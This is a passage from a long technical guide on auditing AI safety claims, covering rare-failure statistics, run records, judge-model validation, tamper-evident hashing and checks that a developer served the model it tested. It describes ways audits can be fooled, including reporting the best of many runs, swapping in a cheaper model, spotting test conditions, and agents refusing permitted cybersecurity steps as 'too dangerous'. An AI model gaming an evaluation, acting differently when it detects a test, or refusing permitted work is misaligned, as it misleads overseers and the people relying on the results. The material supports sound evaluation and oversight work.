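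The study also counted how often agents broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Two of the six pairings each had no violations in 52 runs, and one had five. However, 52 clean runs only support a violation rate below about 5.6%. If two pairings had the same true rate and five violations between them, all five would fall in one pairing about 6% of the time. A gap this large is even more likely between the highest and lowest of six pairings. The seven highest scores in the study all came from runs that broke the rules, so an auditor who looked only at the best results would be badly misled.

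### Whether three samples per prompt are enough

Whether a model refuses a prompt can also vary between runs. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, revised a 2025 study that sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got different labels across the 20 attempts. Some of this variation came from changing the temperature, but at a fixed temperature of 1, labels still changed across seeds for 13% to 24% of prompts.

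Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, a single sample matched the majority label from all 20 attempts 92.5% of the time, and three samples matched it 95.1% of the time. In the October 2026 revision, Larsen says one sample is enough at temperature zero but suggests more than three at temperature 1, where three samples match the majority of five only 94.8% of the time.

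This advice covers how many samples an auditor needs to learn what the model usually does with a given prompt, whereas the developer's 1% claim is about how often the model fails. If a model fails 10% of the time on every prompt, a majority vote over enough samples would label every prompt safe and produce a reported failure rate of zero, even though users would still get a harmful answer once in ten attempts. An auditor testing a failure rate therefore has to count every failure instead of taking a majority vote.

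The advice can also make a test look bigger than it is. One hundred prompts with three samples each give 300 trials, but at ρ = 0.5 these are equivalent to only 150 independent trials, short of the 299 needed for "under 1%". If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2%, compared with 1.0% for 300 different prompts sampled once each. Tripling the samples on those 300 prompts lowers the bound to about 0.7%, but running the same 900 trials on 900 different prompts lowers it to 0.3%.

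Larsen's data suggest that failures cluster. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model produced any full compliance in 20 attempts. Among those, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. Three samples are a sensible minimum for finding unstable prompts, and Larsen is right that one sample can't give a reliable verdict on each of them. But to estimate the average rate across a class, taking one sample from each of many prompts is more efficient.

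The study used direct requests and models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larger models may be more or less stable. Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, 89% of which fell below Larsen's threshold for stability. Auditors testing weapons requests shouldn't assume the same flip rate.

### Stopping early without weakening the test

Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 per trial, 299 clean trials cost about $60,000, and the 2,995 needed to support a claim of "under 0.1%" cost about $600,000, so an auditor will want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear.

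An auditor can safely stop a test early once the model can no longer pass. If the plan allows four failures in 913 trials, for example, the auditor can stop at the fifth failure. But adding trials until the model passes makes a false pass more likely. Suppose an auditor plans 299 trials with no failures allowed, extends the test to 473 if one occurs, then to 628 if there are two, and so on. Each stage would be valid as a separate test, but a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of the first five stages about 12% of the time, more than double the intended 5%.

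*Anytime-valid* statistical methods have error guarantees that hold no matter when testing stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the idea as a bet against the hypothesis that the auditor wants to reject, at odds that would be fair if that hypothesis were true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

For a 1% limit, the auditor could start with $1 and bet that the true failure rate is 0.2%. Each clean trial multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, which cuts it to a fifth. If the true rate is 1% or more, the money has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every trial and pass the model if the total reaches $20. This takes 373 trials with no failures and 574 with one. The fixed plans take 299 and 473, so being able to stop at any time adds about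 75 to 100 trials. The auditor should register the 0.2% figure in advance, along with the rest of the plan.

When failures are rare, the number of trials needed depends heavily on the statistical method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general anytime-valid formula, meaning that its error range holds at every sample size. At a 95% confidence level, the formula requires about 32,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, because it doesn't use the low variance of rare events. An auditor should calculate how many trials an anytime-valid method requires at the expected failure rate before adopting it.

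These methods can also let the auditor choose items during the audit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a framework that permits any scheme for sampling and stopping. This is useful for finding the areas where a system performs worst, though the failure rate in those areas still can't be used as the system's average failure rate.

Optstop, a Bayesian tool from Pilditch at the UK AI Security Institute, stops testing an item or group of items once the estimate is precise enough. In nine test set-ups with about 200 items and ten planned attempts per item, it would have avoided 57% to 97% of the attempts. The shortened tests gave scores within 0.022 of the full ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

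That is accurate enough for many capability tests but not for a 1% limit. The default goal is a range 5 points wide, and a range from 0% to 5% doesn't show whether a model is below 1%. When the measured rate is under 1%, optstop requires a range one-fifth as wide, but none of the nine set-ups had a rate that low. Pilditch tested this safeguard separately in a simulation, where ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch warns that the problem can be worse near 0% or 100%.

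*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by the choice of stopping time only under certain conditions. Pilditch relies on a version of the common argument that Bayesian methods are unaffected by this choice. An auditor could use optstop to save money on an exploratory test, then run the final test of a safety limit with a fixed number of trials or an anytime-valid method.

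### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Showing that a system fails at most once in a million requests would take about three million trials without a failure, far more than most audits can run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict such rare failures from smaller tests. It uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces the harmful behavior in response to that query. This probability is tiny for most queries but larger for a few. The method measures how the highest probabilities grow as the test includes more queries, then extends the trend to the number of queries the model will receive in use. On logarithmic scales, going from a large test to billions of queries requires only a little more extrapolation.

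Estimating each query's probability of producing harm gives an auditor more information than counting failures. Two models might each pass 1,000 trials without a failure, even though one has several queries with a 0.1% chance of producing harm and the other has none above 0.0001%. To detect that difference, the auditor needs many samples per query or access to the model's token probabilities, which a hosted interface may not provide.

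The forecast assumes that the trend among the highest probabilities continues beyond the tested range and that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. The test can't fully check either assumption. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests drawing queries from past usage or a small beta test, and revising the forecast as real traffic arrives. It leaves uncertainty estimates for the forecasts to future work, and without them an auditor can't apply a decision rule that requires the upper bound to fall below a limit. An auditor can still use a forecast to decide which behaviors deserve more trials, or to warn a developer that a model with no failures in testing is likely to fail once millions of people use it.

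## Recording and scoring the runs so that others can check them

After the trials, the evidence for a finding is a set of files. A second auditor needs these files to re-score the answers, re-run the test or design an independent re-test. Some of the files' contents, such as a hosted model's exact answers, usually cannot be recreated later.

### What goes into the run record

The table shows the record of a hypothetical audit of the 1% claim. The registered plan allows up to four failures in 913 trials. The last column lists the checks each field makes possible.

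| Field | Example entry | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model M, version 2026-09-14, as named in every response | Re-run, re-test |
| Provider | The developer's public interface | Re-run, re-test |
| Serving details | US region, standard speed; hardware and numerical format undisclosed | Re-run |
| System prompt | None sent | Re-run, re-test |
| Safeguards | On, with fallback to other models off | Re-run, re-test |
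| Inference settings | Default effort, limit of 8,000 tokens, temperature not adjustable | Re-run, re-test |
| Seeds | Provider accepts none | Re-run, if exact |
| Items | 913 prompts from 913 separate scenarios; final set, version 1.0 | Re-score, re-run |
| Trials per item | One | Re-score, re-run |
| Exclusions and retries | 11 requests timed out with no text; all 11 succeeded on a second try; no exclusions | Re-score, re-run |
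| Code version | Commit 4f2a9c1 (a code that identifies one exact state of the software) | Re-score, re-run |
| Raw outputs | 913 complete answers and 11 error messages | Re-score |
| Scorer | Judge model J, version 2026-08-02, with its prompt and settings; two people; grading guide 3 | Re-score, re-test |
| Scorer's outputs | Judge flagged 9 answers; people confirmed 3 of them and found no other failures | Re-score |
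| Dates | October 5–7, 2026, with a time for each request | Re-run |

Three failures in 913 trials is a rate of 0.33%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.85%, so the model passes.

A second auditor learns more from entries such as "none sent" and "undisclosed" than from a blank. If the temperature field is blank, the second auditor can't tell whether the provider doesn't offer that setting or the first auditor forgot to record it, and only the omission would be a fault in the audit.

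Resending a request after a time-out is acceptable if the model returned nothing. But some test software also resends a request when it can't read the answer, and the unreadable answer may have been a harmful one. Auditors should record every response, including those the software replaced, and specify in the plan which one counts.

Even if a provider accepts seeds, a logged seed may not reproduce the answer, because server load can change how numbers are rounded. The seed is still worth recording, since it takes almost no space to store and helps reproduce the answer when the auditor controls the server.

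Software should write these entries, because people describe their settings inaccurately. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that does this. For each run, it saves the model, temperature, seed, code version and the full command that started the run. It then adds a line for every call to the model, with the time, token count and any error. The paper also reports that when the team repeated one of its earlier experiments under fixed conditions, a striking result disappeared.

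The International Network recommends labeling each run as a debugging, development or final run. Labels make it harder to present a lucky development run as the final test. They work best with consecutive run numbers, because a missing run then leaves a gap in the sequence.

The Network doesn't say which records an evaluator with little money should prioritize. The sensible choice is to save what nobody can recreate, such as the raw outputs, the details returned with each response and the dates. An auditor can still clarify the description of the method later. Storing 913 text answers costs almost nothing compared with generating and grading them.

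### Guidance on records and current practice

The Network's guidance is its first on best practice, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). It covers most of the fields in the table. It recommends that evaluators keep the full logs of both the tested model and the judge model, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, and inference and scoring settings. They should also record whether safeguards were on and any attempts to bypass them. The list doesn't separately mention seeds, retries or excluded trials, so an auditor who follows it exactly could still leave out the information needed to check the count.

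NIST released its draft guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The Network's guidance, which appeared in July, still cites the draft. Both documents are voluntary, and they are meant to complement each other. The NIST draft includes a section on analyzing and reporting results, while the Network's guidance leaves out interpretation and gives more detail for third-party evaluators.

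Other proposals standardize the form of the record. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a machine-readable format with four blocks: who produced the result and how, which model they tested, which settings they used and how to interpret the scores. Individual prompts and outputs are optional. Without them, the record can help readers compare published scores, but nobody can re-score the runs. *Audit Cards* (2025) adds information about the audit itself, including who the auditor was, what access they had and who reviewed the work. A customer deciding whether to trust a result needs this information as much as the settings.

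Published results rarely include even the basic settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool that gathers published evaluation results and flags what is missing. It covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The tool's minimum for a reproducible result is the temperature and the token limit, plus the scaffold, test plan and limits for agents. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked the test plan and the limits.

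The tool had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, while the developers had filled in none.

The figures cover only what people publish, so an evaluator may have kept a complete record without publishing it. Some temperatures may also be missing because the model doesn't let users set one. But the minimum doesn't include seeds or hardware, so a result can meet it and still be impossible to reproduce exactly.

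Only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party, so readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of results contained differences larger than the tool's 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs will differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance, and readers can't tell which without the settings and the number of trials.

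Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about what they need from a report. Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy participants wanted to know whether someone else could repeat the test. Every policy participant wanted to know who had reported the result. Incomplete documentation worried mainly policy participants and others who use scores to make decisions. The tool therefore offers a plain-language summary and a detailed research view of the same record. An audit could do the same, as long as readers can trace the summary back to the individual trials.

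### How the scoring pipeline changes a score

Two auditors can calculate very different scores from the same model's answers, even when those answers are identical. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. They looked for choices in the test procedure that changed a score while the model stayed the same, and found 15 recurring kinds of fault.

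They measured the effect in two ways. In re-scoring, they changed only a step after generation, such as the rule for extracting an answer from the text, so any difference had to come from that step. In re-generation, they changed an earlier step, such as the prompt or the token limit, and collected new outputs.

| Change in procedure | Model | Score before | Score after | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
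| Accept an answer that starts correctly, instead of requiring an exact match | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | Re-scoring |
| Count unreadable answers as wrong, instead of leaving them out | Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 0.2% | Re-scoring |
| Raise the limit on answer length from 5 tokens to 16 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% | Re-generation |

Gemma-4's perfect score came from only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% without answering any questions. Its provider rejected every request because the token limit was below the required minimum of 16, and returned error messages instead. The scoring program searched these messages for answer letters and occasionally found the right one.

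Another benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while it was still reasoning, so it returned nothing. Removing that rule and giving the model room to finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

Faults like these usually make a model look worse in a capability test, where a score near zero is likely to prompt an investigation, but in a refusal test they can make it look safer. An empty answer or an error message contains no weapons instructions, so a careless scorer will mark either as safe. Suppose that 313 of the 913 requests in the example had failed because of a fault in the auditor's software, and the model had given harmful help in four of the other 600. The model would pass if the auditor counted four harmful answers in 913 requests, but not with the correct count of four in 600, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5%.

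An empty answer can also, however, come from the developer's safety filter blocking the reply. Customers would get the same result, so the trial should count as safe. Auditors should therefore record the error code for each failed request and include a rule for each kind of error in the plan.

The benchmarks' documentation was a poor guide to what their software did. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks and couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. One benchmark's paper specified a temperature of 1.0, but its program in effect always picked the most likely token. For Primus-Merged, switching between these two ways of picking tokens changed whether the answer was right on 274 of 500 questions and moved the score by 40 points. An auditor who followed the paper and a developer who ran the program would both believe they had used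 the published method.

Some scoring decisions have more than one reasonable option. On multiple-choice questions, a scorer can read the answer the model writes or compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. A developer could favor either model by choosing the method that suits it, so the registered plan should name one.

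The answer key can also be wrong. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions where most of the models disagreed with a benchmark's official answer. An automated check against outside sources confirmed errors in 238 of the 998 questions it examined. These were the most suspicious questions, so the 24% error rate can't be applied to all the questions.

When the team applied one consistent procedure across the benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. A claim that one model is safer than another could be just as fragile. The study covers only cybersecurity, where answers often have a strict format that makes extraction errors easy to detect. Faults in token limits, extraction and counting may well occur in other fields, but the study didn't test that.

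### Validating a judge model against people

Harmful answers can take many forms, so a test of whether an AI system will help with weapons usually needs a judge model to score the answers. The Network recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample. If harmful answers are rare, the sample will contain few of them, so the judge can agree with people on almost every answer and still miss most of the harmful ones.

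In the example audit, people found three failures in 913 answers. The judge agreed with them on 907 answers, or 99.3%. A useless judge that marked every answer safe would have agreed on 910, or 99.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The useless judge gets a kappa of 0, and the judge in the example gets about 0.5. Tetteh and colleagues found a kappa of 0.39 between a judge model and their own pattern-matching program, and used the judge only as a cross-check. They also cite work in which a judge model agreed with people about 80% of the time. That may be enough for comparing the general quality of answers, but if the failure rate is 1%, errors on one answer in five would far outnumber the real failures.

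Even kappa combines two kinds of error that have different consequences. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The judge will report a failure rate of about

ps + (1 − p)f

If the true failure rate is 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the reported rate is 1.4%. The model meets the limit but appears to break it, because about two-thirds of the flags are mistakes. The judge would flag only about 13 of the 913 answers, so people can read every flagged answer to find the mistakes.

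Missed failures are harder to find because they are hidden among hundreds of safe answers. In the example, the judge marked 904 answers safe. Suppose people had read a random 200 of them and found no failures. At 95% confidence, the rest could still contain as many as 11, enough to turn a pass into a clear fail. The plan allows four failures and people have already confirmed three, so even two missed failures would turn a pass into a fail. To rule out two or more, people would have to read 702 of the 904 answers, and it would be simpler to read them all.

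When a test is too large for that, the auditor can check the judge on answers already known to be harmful, for example from a weaker model or a version without safeguards. If the judge flags 299 out of 299, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of such answers. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises oversampling categories that are rare but important. But the tested model's failures may be subtler than the answers used to check the judge. A judge that recognizes a full set of instructions may miss a useful hint inside a polite refusal.

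The Network also mentions prediction-powered inference, which takes an estimate from the judge's scores on all the answers and corrects it with a sample that people have graded. Suppose the judge flags 1.4% of all answers, and in a random sample of 200, people overturn two flags and find no missed failures. The correction lowers the estimate by one percentage point, to 0.4%. But the correction has a standard error of about 0.7 points, too large to show whether the failure rate is below a 1% limit. The method is more useful when failures are common.

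People disagree about borderline answers too, so two graders should work separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. The auditor should record both grades and the one they finally agree on. If their disagreements expose a gap in the grading guide, the auditor can correct the guide, but should then re-score every stored answer, because applying the change only to the disputed answers would let the auditor choose the outcome. The auditor should report the results under both versions of the guide.

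### Running the judge more than once

An auditor can measure how much a stochastic judge's verdicts vary by having it score the stored answers twice with the same prompt and settings. Since the answers haven't changed, any differences between the two sets of verdicts come from the judge. Doing this before the final test shows how many verdicts are unstable and whether a clearer grading guide would help.

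The plan also has to specify how to combine several verdicts. Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of flagging a real failure on each pass, and the passes are independent. A majority vote over three passes would catch about 90% of failures, while counting an answer as suspicious after any single flag would catch over 99%. With a 1% false-flag rate on each pass, the second rule could flag about 27 of the 913 answers by mistake. People can read 27 answers in an afternoon, so the extra false alarms are acceptable when testing a safety limit.

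Repeated passes are rarely independent, though. A judge that doesn't recognize a chemical's trade name will miss it every time. The Network suggests using several judges or several grading guides, and a different judge is more likely to catch such an error than another pass by the same one. It also recommends weighing stochastic graders against fixed rules, which always give the same verdict on the same text. Fixed rules work well for checking whether an agent deleted a file, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether an explanation would help someone build a weapon.

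The record should contain the judge's exact version and its full output for each answer, including any explanation. If the provider withdraws the judge, nobody can repeat the scoring, but a second auditor can still read the explanations and compare a new judge's verdicts with the old ones.

### Reading the transcripts

Scores don't show why a model failed or succeeded, so somebody has to read the logs. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from the UK and US government testing institutes, set out a procedure for this. Evaluators first decide what they want to learn, organize the logs in a database and read some by hand. They then choose specific signals to look for, build automated scanners to find them and analyze the results statistically.

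Their worked example began with agents that scored unexpectedly low on 40 cybersecurity challenges, each attempted ten times. The transcripts showed that some agents had refused key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so the score didn't separate inability from unwillingness. The team searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed clear refusals that were worded differently.

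A safety audit can make the opposite mistake. If a broken tool stops an agent from completing a harmful task, the agent may look as safe as one that refused. Logs can also reveal clues that could tell an agent it was being tested. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers discovered this only later.

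Reading every transcript in a large agent test is impractical. Dubois and colleagues suggest picking some at random and adding others that meet specific criteria, such as attempts that reached the token limit, successes with suspiciously few steps, and attempts at tasks where repeated runs gave different results. In a refusal audit, tasks with inconsistent results deserve special attention because they show where the safeguards are unreliable.

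In the worked example, the team removed empty and incomplete runs before analysis. That is reasonable when the purpose is to understand behavior, but an auditor also has to count how often behaviors occur, and runs may end early for reasons connected with safety. For example, an agent might crash the test environment while doing something it shouldn't. The auditor should filter a copy of the data, keep the original, and report how many runs each filter removed.

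Auditors should run the same checks for faults whether or not their results match the developer's published scores. The Network advises comparing early results with those scores and investigating large differences, since a badly configured server can degrade a model. GPT-5.4's 0.3% shows how useful that can be. But an auditor who looks for faults only when the results disagree with the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. The record should list every correction, with the score before and after it.

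Many of these problems affect everyone who uses the same benchmark. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends a public list of known faults for each benchmark, because reports of them are now scattered across papers, blog posts and social media. It also recommends that logs follow a standard format and that developers release their logs by default, with controls on who can see them.

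### Privacy, dangerous answers and leaked tests

A complete run record can do harm if it gets out. The three failures in the example are usable instructions for part of a weapon. Prompts drawn from real conversations may contain names, health details or other private information. And if the prompts become public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

There is no settled rule about how much to share. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, notes that disclosure norms vary because developers, government agencies and outside evaluators have different roles and interests.

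Removing sensitive material makes the record safer to share but harder to check. Names and addresses seldom affect a grade, so the auditor can usually replace them with invented ones in the shared copy. Dangerous details do affect the grade, which makes the answers that most need checking the hardest to share. If the auditor deletes the quantities and temperatures from a set of instructions, a second grader can no longer judge whether the instructions would have worked.

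A better solution is to divide the record by who needs it. The public can have the settings, the decision rule, the scoring code, a few harmless sample prompts, and the numbers of trials, failures and exclusions. A second laboratory that has agreed to keep the material secure can have all the prompts and most of the answers. The most dangerous answers can stay on a computer without an internet connection, where approved graders come to read them. Berriche and colleagues used a milder version of this approach, publishing their software and total scores but withholding individual questions from the public data.

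The grading guide may need the same treatment, because explaining which details turn a vague answer into a useful one gives readers hints. The public version can describe the grades in general terms, but the second laboratory needs the full text to measure the same thing as the first.

### Hashed and sealed records

An auditor who can't publish a record can still make it hard to alter unnoticed. A hash function turns any text into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code however long the text is. Changing a single comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code or to recover the text from its code.

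After the last trial and before scoring, the auditor can hash each trial's entry, list the hashes and hash the list. The auditor then publishes this final hash or sends it to several parties. If someone later edits an answer or drops a trial, the recomputed hash will no longer match the original. The auditor can also reveal one disputed trial without the rest by handing over its entry and the list of hashes.

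Plain hashes can reveal information about the entries. Many refusals use the same stock sentence and would have the same hash, so an outsider could count them. Someone who suspected that a certain prompt was in the test could hash it and look for a match. The auditor can prevent both by adding a different secret random string to each entry before hashing it. The auditor has to keep those strings safe, because nobody can verify the entries without them.

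Hashing doesn't replace storing the text. The tool described by Tetteh and colleagues keeps only hashes of each prompt and response unless the user asks it to save the full text. This protects sensitive material, but nobody can re-score a response from its hash. A second auditor usually can't regenerate the answers and compare hashes either, because one different word in a long answer changes the whole hash, and the new hash doesn't show that the rest of the answer was the same.

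The full text therefore has to be kept in encrypted form by someone who doesn't benefit from losing it. An unfavorable record may disappear if only the developer holds it, and nobody can check the auditor if only the auditor does. An independent custodian is safer, with a contract that specifies who may open the record, for what purpose and until when.

A matching hash proves only that the record hasn't changed since the auditor sealed it. Proving that the answers came from the model named in the record takes separate evidence. An auditor could also run the test three times and seal only the best run, and the hash would still match. To make that harder, the auditor can announce each run to the custodian before it starts and account for every announced run in the final report, including those that crashed.

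## Checking that the developer tested the model it says it tested

An unaltered run record may still come from a different model than the one it names. Random variation makes this hard to detect, because a developer can blame chance for almost any mismatch. The developer could report only its best run, test a safer version than the one it releases, or save money by serving customers a cheaper model.

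A mismatch can also be an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug blocked the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor who finds a mismatch therefore still has to determine what caused it.

### Stopping a developer from reporting its best run

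Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will look about 2.3 points better than the average (1.5 × 1.54, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard bell curve). The best of 27 will look about 3 points better. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the top scorer.

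The effect on a pass-or-fail test can be larger. Under the 913-trial plan, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer runs the test on that model ten times in private, the chance of getting at least one pass to report rises to about 40%.

The auditor can remove this advantage by controlling the random draws. The developer first commits to a model by giving the auditor a hash of its weights and settings. The auditor then draws new seeds, one for each trial, and the developer runs the test with them. Every run counts toward the result. Practice runs no longer help, because luck with old seeds doesn't carry over to new ones, and the chance of a false pass returns to 5%. If a run crashes, the developer has to repeat it with the same seeds, so it can't use a crash to get new draws.

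A developer who knew the seeds in advance could keep making small changes to the model until one version passed. If each change reshuffled the outcomes, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions with a true rate of 1% would pass. Using new seeds doesn't help if the developer has tuned the model to the test prompts, so the prompts should also stay secret until the developer has finalized the model.

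*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar principle to proprietary AI, one long used to check outsourced computing. The provider commits to a record of its work, and the auditor then checks randomly chosen parts. This works well against a provider that cheats on every answer, but less well against one that cheats on a few. If a developer replaced five harmful answers in a 913-answer record with refusals, an auditor who checked 100 answers at random would have a 56% chance of missing all five. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to check about 410. When failures are rare, it is better to check every answer, which is practical only if each check takes little computation.

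### How Token-DiFR checks each token

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", that takes relatively little compute. It relies on how vLLM and most other modern serving programs choose tokens. The program uses a seed to generate a random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies that number by the temperature, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the right distribution, each token has exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it.

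The check has six steps:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the weights, numerical format, inference settings, sampling method and seeds.
2. The developer generates the answers as usual and hands over the tokens.
3. The auditor feeds each prompt and its answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position in one pass. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer.
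4. The auditor adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token with the highest total at each position.
5. The auditor subtracts the total for the developer's token from that highest total. If the tokens match, the gap is zero.
6. The auditor caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest set-ups.

The table applies this to the customer-support agent with four possible actions, at temperature 1.

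| Next action | Score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 1.27 | 2.62 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Deny the request | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

The trusted copy picks "escalate the case". If the developer's record has "look up the order", the gap is 0.02, which harmless rounding could explain. If the record has "deny the request", the gap is 3.22, which is far too large for rounding, so the developer probably used a different model, setting or seed.

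Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest set-ups. They then compressed the models' weights from 16 bits to 4, a common way to make serving cheaper. When they compared a random batch of 300 tokens (roughly a page of text) from a compressed model with one from an honest model, the compressed model's average gap was larger more than 99.9% of the time.

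An auditor also needs to keep false alarms rare. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the paper gives a stricter measure that considers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. On this measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, detection of the 4-bit version scored 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000.

Smaller changes are harder to detect if the honest set-ups vary. When the auditor and provider used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the honest results for Qwen3-30B-A3B came from two types of GPU, the standard score couldn't reliably detect this change even with 10,000 tokens. A simpler statistic, the average improbability of the tokens according to the trusted copy, did detect it. This statistic doesn't need a shared seed, but a dishonest provider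 can fool it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model. The auditor can calculate both measures from the same data.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which set-ups the auditor accepts as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues left out the results from one serving program because its gaps were as large as those from a mild form of compression. An honest developer who used that program could therefore fail the check. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, an auditor who checks 50 batches has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The plan should therefore specify how many alarms count as evidence.

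Token-DiFR usually checks a batch as a whole, which could hide a few replaced answers. Each answer can be checked separately, but this works better for long answers. In the experiment, the method detected tokens generated with the wrong seed almost perfectly in batches of 100 tokens, but much less reliably in batches of ten, so a one-line refusal may be too short to check by itself.

Token-DiFR's main limitation is that the auditor needs access to the weights, so it can't check a closed model from outside. Except at temperature zero, the provider must also accept seeds and disclose its sampling method. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature-zero requests to check five companies that serve the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. Two were close to the set-ups they advertised, and three differed more. At least two of those three used an older prompt format, so the differences don't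 prove that they served a worse model. A dishonest provider could pass such a check by serving the right model only at temperature zero.

### Why both sides have secrets

The developer of a closed model has good reason not to hand over the weights, because they are expensive to create and dangerous to lose. The auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test items. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this conflict the mutual privacy problem and argues that most proposals protect the developer but neglect the evaluator.

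An AI developer could use one version of its system for the test and give customers another. Volkswagen did something similar in its emissions scandal. Its cars contained software that recognized the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and weakened the emission controls at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

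When an auditor uses the developer's own interface, the developer's servers receive every prompt. Some developers promise not to keep the data, but an auditor may be unable to verify that they keep this promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and did not use their fully private one.

Auditors who keep their methods secret from the developer lose useful help, because developers know their models best. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors more information about the model, even if the auditors then have to rediscover some things the developer knows. An auditor can also discuss methods with the developer during the exploratory stage and keep only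 the final test items secret.

### Running the test inside protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The enclave hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that only the hardware holds. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature and compare the hash with the published software's hash.

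The developer and the auditor each check this signed statement. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test items and code. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, with another signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, items and code. Customers can then use the model inside another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. This check prevents the developer from passing the audit with one model and serving another.

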